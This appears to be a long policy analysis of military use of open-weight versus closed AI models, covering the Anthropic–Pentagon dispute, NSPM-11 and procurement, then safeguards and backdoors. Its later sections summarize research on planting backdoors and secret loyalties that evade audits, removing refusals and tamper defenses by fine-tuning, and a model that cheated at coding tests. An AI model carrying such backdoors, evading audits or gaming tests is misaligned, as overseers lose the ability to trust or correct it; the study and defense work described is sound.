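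Lambert thinks much of the value now lies in the harness. He said that if someone released an excellent two-trillion-parameter model, it "almost doesn't matter" to people who don't understand the harness and tools needed to turn it into a system like Claude. He was talking about open models in general, but the point applies to an agency that owns only its weights. Palantir runs Nemotron in its own industry-specific harnesses, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir, Nvidia bring Nemotron open models to sovereign AI*. Both companies also offer engineering help with deployment and with the models themselves.

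Agencies already depended on integrators when they used closed models. An agency that used Claude through Palantir's platform depended on Anthropic for the model and on Palantir for nearly everything else. Replacing Claude with Nemotron removes most of the agency's dependence on a model developer, but it still depends on Palantir.

It also gives the integrator more work. Anthropic itself trained Claude Gov, for example to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. If an agency uses Palantir's engine, Palantir builds the custom model as well as the software around it. The agency may end up with training examples, tests and settings that only Palantir's engineers fully understand.

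The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how hard it is to replace only the model. In March 2026, its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department is huge and had several other suppliers to choose from. Replacing an integrator's platform would presumably take longer, since the models, the data and the staff's habits all depend on it.

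An integrator has different reasons than a developer for using its power. Anthropic limited Claude's use because of its views on what the model could safely do and what governments should not do. Palantir earns a large part of its income from government work and has little reason to refuse a lawful request. An agency is more likely to worry about an integrator's prices and slow repairs than about a refusal. People who hoped companies would restrain military AI therefore can't expect much from integrators, which can still make things difficult for the government but probably don't want to.

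Agencies can use the contract to reduce their dependence on a contractor, if they plan for it early enough. The retrained weights are the easiest to ask for. An agency would also want the training examples, the tests, the access rules and a description of its data connections, all in a form that another contractor could use. The Pentagon has not always done this well. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI as "conflicted," and traces problems to its purchase of Project Maven.

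An agency could also avoid the integrator by hiring its own engineers and using free software, as the Army did on a small scale with TRACLM. It would then be the only party able to stop, alter or observe the model. It would still need to keep buying chips and have someone maintain them. If it had chosen Nemotron, the supplier would most likely be Nvidia, which gives the models away and can't take them back, but also sells a software suite for running them.

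## What governments have ordered, and which models they use

The US government increasingly wants military AI that no supplier can take back. Its written orders require contracts without usage limits and systems that no company can switch off, but they don't require open weights. Suppliers of closed models can at least promise both in writing. Most of the models Pentagon staff are known to use are closed.

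### The action plan and the January memo

In July 2025, the Trump administration made a general case for open weights in *America's AI Action Plan*. It argued that open models let start-ups build products without depending on a closed provider, and that they suit businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to one. It also saw "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming world standards, much as Clegg had argued for Llama.

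But the plan left developers to decide whether to release weights. It promised a supportive environment for open models and did not tell agencies to prefer them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the administration's approach at that time as hands-off, on the theory that this would help American companies beat China.

Six months later, on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo with firmer instructions for the Department of War (2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He also gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it.

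Hegseth did not mention open weights, but his instructions affect them. The contract clause doesn't apply to a model downloaded for free without a contract, but the instruction about usage policies is broader. Llama 4's ban on military use is the kind of constraint Hegseth wanted to avoid. The department depends on Meta's waiver to use that model, whereas it needs no waiver to use a model under Apache 2.0.

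The instruction covers written policies but not refusals trained into a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would therefore easily meet its requirements, even though the model refused nearly all of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. Hegseth's only complaint about training was that ideological "tuning" might keep a model from answering truthfully.

Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old." He told program managers to insist on modular systems, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this requirement, integrators should be easier to replace. But the requirement covers only interfaces and does not entitle the government to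 any company's model weights.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already trying to get Anthropic to agree to this language. The company had won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its terms for defense users were looser than its commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance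 law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors that would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

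At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company under two laws. Even so, his department kept pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one while it considered the case because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. In August Lin struck down the other as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

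On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News reports that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate a company that had refused to allow those two uses. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

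With an open model under Apache 2.0, the Pentagon would have had no terms to negotiate. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two bans, so the whole dispute was about what the Pentagon would promise. The resulting order instead addresses whether a company can interfere with a system.

### Reading section 2(c) of NSPM-11

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the memo came from the Anthropic dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

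Section 2(c) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. They must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions:

- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

They may do this "through contractual clauses or other means."

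If "capability" is read literally, a promise of uninterrupted service could never bring a hosted model into compliance, because the company could still switch off its servers and argue about the breach afterwards. But Trump can't have meant that contracts are useless, since the same sentence offers them as a means of compliance. A contract does remove the capability if it requires the developer to deliver a fixed copy to machines that the government controls. Officials also seem likely to accept a simple promise in practice, because they would otherwise have to give up many useful services.

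An agency that runs an open model on its own hardware doesn't have this problem with the developer, because the setup itself meets the requirement. With a closed model, the agency has to negotiate for the same protection and check that it is in place.

The difference is smaller for a closed model that already runs in a government enclave. The copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks arguably met section 2(c) of the order before Trump signed it, since Anthropic could neither stop nor change that copy. Many people nonetheless regard the order as a response to Anthropic.

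The main doubt, which the memorandum doesn't settle, is whether trained refusals count as a developer preventing some uses of the system. One could say they do, because the developer decides before delivery which requests a model will refuse. If they count, retraining an open model to remove them also becomes a way to comply.

Section 2(c) also covers a whole AI "system" and applies to any company, including a cloud host or an integrator. An agency therefore does not comply if it downloads Nemotron but lets a contractor keep the administrator passwords.

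*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet published with the memorandum, describes the rule as barring any entity from disabling, degrading or modifying such a system without prior approval. In the memorandum itself, the exception for approval seems to apply only to modification. The difference could matter if a developer wanted an emergency switch for a model that turned out to be dangerous. The government could agree to one under the fact sheet's version, but the stricter reading would forbid the switch even with government approval.

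### How the rule is enforced

Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agency heads to terminate contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

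The rule in section 2(c) covers what a company could do, but the penalty in section 3(b) applies to what it has done. A cloud company that could cut off the Army but never has would seem safe from termination, though the agency might still be out of compliance. A developer that publishes its weights and has no federal contract faces no penalty under section 3(b).

The exceptions are useful to the government too. Breaking Defense connects them to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities that the National Security Agency was using. The government evidently wants to be able to drop a supplier that sets conditions, but to keep using its product if it can't easily be replaced.

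NSPM-11 gives no preference to open models either. Section 2(b) directs agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" technology from a range of suppliers. They may customize models or build their own where a commercial solution isn't appropriate for security or mission reasons. That leaves plenty of room for work like the Army's TRACLM but makes commercial products the normal choice.

### The search for a clause

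Jessica Tillipman, a federal procurement specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to carry out the policy contract by contract. She was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, also thought the effect would depend on the contracts officials write.

The memorandum set a deadline of September 3 for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, and October 3 for a review of procurement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause for section 2(c) since then. It may have put instructions in the classified annex, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether hosted models comply.

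*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October 20 memo by John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, gives buyers templates for enforcing Trump's 2025 order on "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI. The templates cover a memo selecting transparency requirements, instructions to bidders and contract terms. Buyers may adapt them to the risk of each purchase.

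An attachment to Tenaglia's memo says that contractors closer to a model's original developer will generally have more information about it. This is a disadvantage for open models that reach the Pentagon through an integrator. Palantir can document what it did to Nemotron, but for the original training it mostly has to rely on what Nvidia has disclosed. A future clause on section 2(c) could instead favor open models, because an integrator with a copy of the weights can promise more credibly than a reseller of a hosted model that the developer won't interfere.

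A General Services Administration draft clause for civilian agencies from early 2026 would give the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The government would own custom work done under the contract, while contractors would keep their base models.

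An irrevocable license gives an agency the legal right to use the system, but the agency still needs somebody to run it. If the model runs on the contractor's servers and access fails, the agency has a good legal claim but cannot use the model. The General Services Administration later revised the draft clause and took comments until August 3, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The revised clause also binds subcontractors, depending on their role.

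### The case for holding the weights

CSIS argues for letting contractors compete to retune models, by analogy with how the Pentagon maintains hardware. When the Army chose its next assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for modular design. It accepted the higher bid from a company that would hand over the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS thinks an AI system without accessible weights presents a similar problem.

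The comparison between model weights and an aircraft's technical data is partly right. A competing contractor needs the weights to retrain the model, but they are less informative because nobody can read them and see how the model works.

CSIS also expects open models to help the government bargain with closed suppliers and to keep the market from shrinking to a few companies. The Pentagon could get both benefits without using open models much, as long as it was able to use them. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked for a proper estimate of the costs.

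In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026), a retired major general who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, argues that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. He says closed AI models create this risk because the provider can change the model or restrict access overnight. Marks wants the government to use open-weight models on its own infrastructure, where it can audit and adapt them regardless of any company's priorities.

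Marks's argument is right about a service that runs on the developer's machines, but much less so about a fixed copy in an enclave. Marks's main example is Anthropic's public Fable 5 model, which reportedly refused harmless questions about biology, but the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov. An open model can also become an agency's single point of failure if the agency builds everything on it and later finds a serious fault.

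### The case against

After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, regrets that the department relied on a single supplier for its classified networks. He promised in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* that it would never do so again. On this view, the Pentagon doesn't need to hold the weights because it can switch to another company's model if one withdraws. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, said the department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers."

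Having several suppliers protects a government if one company refuses or falls behind. But the substitutes have to be in place beforehand. Michael admitted that he couldn't simply turn on other models when the dispute began, because connecting each one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

The suppliers might also refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the companies replacing Anthropic, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Both companies have accepted the Pentagon's terms and may well keep doing so. But having several suppliers protects the Pentagon less against refusals if their staff share the same worries.

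Closed models have also generally been more capable than open ones, and their developers do the work of improving them. When an agency builds its own model from an open one, anyone, including an adversary, can download the original and look for weaknesses, which isn't possible with a closed model. Retraining changes the model, but probably not enough to remove every weakness it inherited.

Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days makes this choice harder. An agency can download a new open model on the day of its release, but must then install, retrain and test it, and getting permission to use it could easily take the rest of the month.

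Suppliers of closed models haven't always delivered quickly either. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, according to Vincent. They arrived at the end of August, almost nine months later. These were first installations, though, and updates should be quicker.

The 30-day target is also in tension with section 2(c). A government that wants every new version depends on the developer to keep supplying them, and must examine each one quickly for its approval to mean anything. Hegseth openly accepted part of this risk, writing that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," which roughly means models that don't quite do what people intend.

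People who sympathize with Anthropic have a more basic objection, that the rule protects the government from companies but gives people no protection from the government. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for civil liberties, but it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so the government mostly polices itself. Supporters can reply that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that Congress and the courts exist to restrain those officials. That reply is strong on the principle, but somewhat weaker on surveillance if Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind the technology.

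### What the Pentagon uses

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use." *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI. A later White House fact sheet gives the total as eight.

The inclusion of Nvidia, with its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up whose business is open models, means that the Pentagon wanted open weights among its options. It doesn't show how much the Pentagon uses them. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, but they would presumably rather sell the Pentagon their closed ones.

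The replacement of Claude is better evidence, because the Pentagon had to choose something else for work already under way. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 10. Work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved months earlier. According to Michael, Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, so his account of users' preferences may not be reliable, but the models he chose to praise were both closed.

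The same is true of unclassified work. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users within five months of its launch. By early July, Kelley reported almost 1.7 million, more than half of the roughly 3 million people the portal is meant to serve. Google's Gemini had little competition on the portal during that period. The figures count everyone who has used the portal, including some who may have tried it only once.

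One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil gave the official no way to connect the models to other software or to an email inbox. Having the weights wouldn't solve this problem. An agency with its own copy of a model could build those connections without asking the developer, but it would still need permission from its own security staff.

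The Pentagon also plans to have models under its own control. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Bloomberg in March 2026 that engineers had begun work on bringing several language models into government-owned environments. The Pentagon could adapt open models instead of training new ones from scratch, which would be very expensive. It already pays Scale AI for a platform that can adapt open models on classified networks. NSPM-11 also calls for officials to plan for more high-security computing facilities, which any large government-owned model would need.

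Nobody outside the government can say how many open models the military runs. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't have to list its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In 2024 CSIS urged the Pentagon to collect data on where its systems contain open models, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have released any such data. The known examples, such as TRACLM, Defense Llama and EdgeRunner's work with the Army, show that open models have some role in specialized and offline work, but not that the role is large.

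### France and China

France has focused more on who supplies its models and where they run. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of only some of its models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services on infrastructure in France, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency.

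This answers the fear of an American shutdown that foreign officials described to Dean Ball. A closed model from a French company, running on French machines, is about as safe from that as an open one. It is more exposed to a shutdown by Mistral itself, unless the ministry holds the weights or has a contract that guarantees them. France can probably accept that risk, since it has far more influence over a company in Paris than over one in San Francisco.

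China's military has turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of the military's procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, the arms maker NORINCO presented the P60, a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support missions by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. The notices show what military units wanted to buy, and NORINCO's presentation was advertising, so neither establishes that the technology works well in the field.

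DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a license that forbade military use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT license, which has no such ban.

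## What can be built into the weights, and what can be done about faults after release

When a license sets no limits on use, as with DeepSeek's R1, a developer that wants limits has to build them into the model before release. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests, but a company like EdgeRunner can train most of those refusals away. Researchers have looked for more durable limits, and a few have proposed locking the weights so that they run only with someone's permission.

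### Leaving material out of the training data

A model can't repeat what it never learned. Fine-tuning tends to restore suppressed knowledge more easily than it teaches new knowledge, so a gap in the original training should be harder to undo than a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on the unfiltered text, and the others trained on text from which the researchers had removed documents on the dangerous subjects.

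Their filter had up to two stages. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen," from a list that another AI model had drawn up. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep those containing harmless biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

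The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one kind of question about dangerous biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing subject. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times longer than safeguards added after the main training.

That is a good result, but it comes from small models tested on multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that another team found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has much less effect on a model's tendencies, such as whether it goes along with harmful requests.

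For a government, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a short course of fine-tuning can probably run a longer one. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A defense ministry with its own biologists could probably afford that.

Filtering looks even less promising for ordinary military knowledge. The Army's manuals are public, and the Army has already trained models on them. A developer that left them out of its training data would mostly give integrators more work. Hacking knowledge is also hard to filter, because attackers and defenders need to know many of the same things.

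A filtered model also lacks the same knowledge whether a government vaccine laboratory or a terrorist is using it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material. This would work because their filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. With an open model, whoever holds the weights decides which documents to supply.

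Some uses that developers object to require no unusual knowledge. Anthropic wanted to prevent mass surveillance of Americans, but a model can help with that by summarizing phone calls and matching names to addresses, which are also routine office tasks. A developer could hardly remove those abilities and still have a model worth releasing.

### Training safeguards to last

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. Some methods simulate an attacker's changes during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards despite them. Others, known as circuit breaking, disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful material.

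Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defenses last only several hundred training steps when outsiders test them, although their inventors often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open models, including five versions with added defenses. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind of modification while keeping most of its general ability.

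Safeguards can also disappear by accident. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. An agency that trains a model on repair manuals might therefore lose a protection it wanted to keep, and it wouldn't know unless it repeated its safety tests. However, EdgeRunner's first round of military training hardly changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused requests.

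O'Brien and colleagues got better results by combining filtering with circuit breaking, though no combination passed every test. Lasting safeguards may deter a hobbyist, but they seem unlikely to delay a government that has engineers and a reason to remove them.

### Encrypted weights and expiring keys

A developer can try to control who runs a model, which filtering can't do, by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to approved machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and whoever owns the machine might copy them at that moment.

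Chipmakers have a partial answer called confidential computing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area with keys fused into the hardware. The processor uses these keys to encrypt data before sending it to memory. A remote user can also check that the chip is genuine and is running the expected program.

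*Tessera* (2026) describes a way to tie models on small devices to specific chips. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that no software can read. The developer encrypts each model with a separate key, then sends that key in a form that only the intended chip can decrypt. A copy of the encrypted file therefore can't be used on any other device.

Trusted hardware protects a model only while the model stays on it, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out. The paper instead builds protection into the model by keeping a small block of the weights secret. Without that block, the model performs little better than chance. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tie a model to traits of a particular machine, such as how many clock cycles its arithmetic takes. They aim only to make the model inconvenient to use elsewhere.

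Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks to be useful in niche applications at best. They note that a locked model isn't really open-weight, because its users can't run it independently. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most hardware can't yet support full chip-level control, although some protection for weights is possible now.

With any of these locks, an approved customer already has a working key, so a developer that changes its mind could cut off access only if the key expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that work like temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another license. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that the manufacturer or a regulator renew such licenses, and said that some commercial hardware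 already used them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support them within a year through changes to their built-in software.

### A chip that asks permission

The most thorough of these designs is in Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every new AI chip. Each block controls some minor but essential function, such as sending data left or right, and works as follows:

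1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its function is disabled.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes this number to an authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
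5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block disables its function again.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The chip holds no secret worth stealing, because the public key can check signatures but not produce them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a chip like the H100. To remove the license requirement, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

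The authorizer can stop a chip by no longer issuing licenses, without sending an "off" signal, which would never reach an air-gapped network. Petrie suggests that in an emergency somebody could carry the numbers out and the licenses back on a storage device. With 10,000 blocks on each of a server's eight chips, the numbers for one renewal would take up about 1.3 megabytes, so this seems practical for an office. It would be less practical for a ship that lost power at sea, because every allowance returns to zero when a chip restarts.

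Suppose the owner is a government that doesn't want to be stopped. The license covers the chip, not a particular model, so refusing it would also stop everything else the chip does. Petrie leaves open who should decide whether to grant licenses, but suggests national regulators or a group of countries. If an American regulator decided, the US government would be licensing its own chips.

A developer that wanted control over its model would have to encrypt the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something close to this, in which an oversight body holds the decryption key, or several parties have to agree before anyone can use it.

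The government could also attack the lock. Petrie treats a state with physical access to the chips as a possible opponent, but the main aim is to stop a secret private project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An agency needs far fewer, since 25 H100s can hold even a model with two trillion parameters. A state laboratory might accept a cost per chip that a smuggler could not afford. If the weights were encrypted, the laboratory would need to extract them only once and could then run them on chips without a lock.

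Most governments wouldn't need to go to that trouble, because they could refuse a locked model. Under NSPM-11, American national security agencies more or less have to refuse a model that a company could disable. Governments can choose from several good models without locks, and a lock invented later can't be added to the copies they already have.

An army would also have good reasons to refuse. Petrie lists the risk that an attacker destroys all the signing keys, which would permanently disable the chips. Backups would reduce this risk, but a commander may still not want weapons or hospitals to depend on the keys.

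Chip locks could work better against foreign governments, which often have to buy American-designed chips. One state would then be controlling another, and the model's developer might have no say. Such a lock would also be a new version of the shutdown foreign officials told Dean Ball they feared.

### What the weights don't reveal

A developer can't cut off an agency that holds its own copy of a model's weights, but holding the copy doesn't reveal what the model learned in training. The model might have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

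In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to favor one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help this politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. They gave this encouragement in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

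Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the behavior in their own models by questioning them. Five methods found nothing, even when the questioner knew what sort of user would trigger it. When the questioner instead knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any method on any of the three models was 17 percent. An automated auditing program couldn't reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones unless it had been told nearly everything.

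Reading the training data worked much better. Another AI model could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though it made more mistakes at that level. But an agency that downloads Llama gets the weights without the data. The developer may not know about a backdoor either, since it collects much of its text from the internet. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

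An agency that has a model's weights can do more than query the model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied an auditor in roughly this position, who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison. They built about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The method that worked best was simply to try about 24,000 candidate triggers and rank them by how often each produced the bad behavior. This found the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put that trigger on the list. A real auditor could try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model should be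 treated as suspect if it is unusually easy to talk out of its refusals.

Some triggers are topics or user attitudes rather than specific words. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors made a model disparage a famous person whenever that person came up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. The same project applies a newer detection method to political censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models, and to a model that had learned to cheat at coding tests.

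Researchers planted most of these behaviors themselves, so the results are little help in estimating how common backdoors are in models that governments use. They do suggest that an audit that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that a model has none. Customers of hosted models have one disadvantage, which is that they can't examine the weights at all. But Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through many organizations, any of which could add unwanted behaviors. An agency that buys a retrained Nemotron has to trust Nvidia, the integrator and everyone who supplied them with data.

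Cryptographic records might eventually let a developer prove that a model came from a particular training process, but somebody would still have to check that the process and the data were sound.

### A fault found after release

Most faults will be ordinary mistakes. For example, an open model might sometimes give a dangerously wrong dose for a common painkiller, and an integrator might have retrained it for combat medics.

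If a university researcher finds the mistake, the developer will probably hear about it quickly and can publish a warning. The developer can't write to everyone affected, because it has no list of them. The download site can count downloads, but not the copies that people made afterwards or the models that others built from them. An agency on an air-gapped network will learn of the warning only if someone on its staff or at its integrator happens to be checking for one.

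The army's medics might find the mistake first. A license such as Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige the army to report it, and the army may have reasons to keep its medics' questions secret. If it doesn't report the mistake, a civilian hospital using the same model could keep getting the wrong dose from it.

Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. Casper and colleagues think such methods could help people enforce licenses and study how open models spread. The methods could also help identify which retrained models might share a fault. But somebody has to provide the weights for comparison, and a military is unlikely to hand over a model trained on secret documents.

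The developer can publish corrected weights, but the agency has to install them and redo its own fine-tuning and tests. If that takes too long, the agency or its integrator can patch the old copy by adding a filter, giving the model a reliable dosing table to consult, or fine-tuning it further. Having the weights means the agency doesn't have to wait for the developer, whereas the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to with Claude. But the agency has to notice the problem and have somebody competent to fix it.

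A developer has more control over a closed model on a classified network than over an open-weight model, but less than over a model it hosts itself. Anthropic couldn't change the Pentagon's copy of Claude on its own, but it knew who had the copy and could contact them.

If a fault is too serious to patch, the developer can only ask people to stop using the model. It can't revoke access, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss.

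Finding faults before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for a hosted one. Casper and colleagues recommend giving access in stages, so a developer can watch how a limited group uses a model before publishing the weights. They also want developers to test what happens when others modify a model. They knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported using deliberately harmful fine-tuning to test it before release.

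### Laws that require a way to stop

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with the veto before the state senate on September 29.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the operation of all of the following:

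- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model "controlled by a developer";
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer."

The bill counts even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative. A copy of an open model on an Army server would therefore have been a derivative, but the duty wouldn't have covered it because the developer didn't control it. The developer could have complied by being able to stop its own training and its own servers. Without the words about control, the definition would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of these models, since no developer could have complied.

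The bill would still have barred developers of open models from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. This included harm done through the model's derivatives.

The bill would not have covered many open models. At first it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to expensive fine-tuned versions of them. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would have cost roughly $14 million at the rate implied by Lambert's estimate, about $6.50 per chip-hour.

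The bill covered only nongovernmental people and organizations, so an agency that trained its own model would not have been a "developer." A developer's duties would not have applied where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract had prohibited a company from keeping the ability to switch off a model, the contract would have taken precedence.

Another, less noticed clause would have reached some copies outside the developer's control. It would have required companies running very large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The requirement could have applied to a cloud company hosting someone else's open model for a large customer, but it would not have applied to an agency's own machines.

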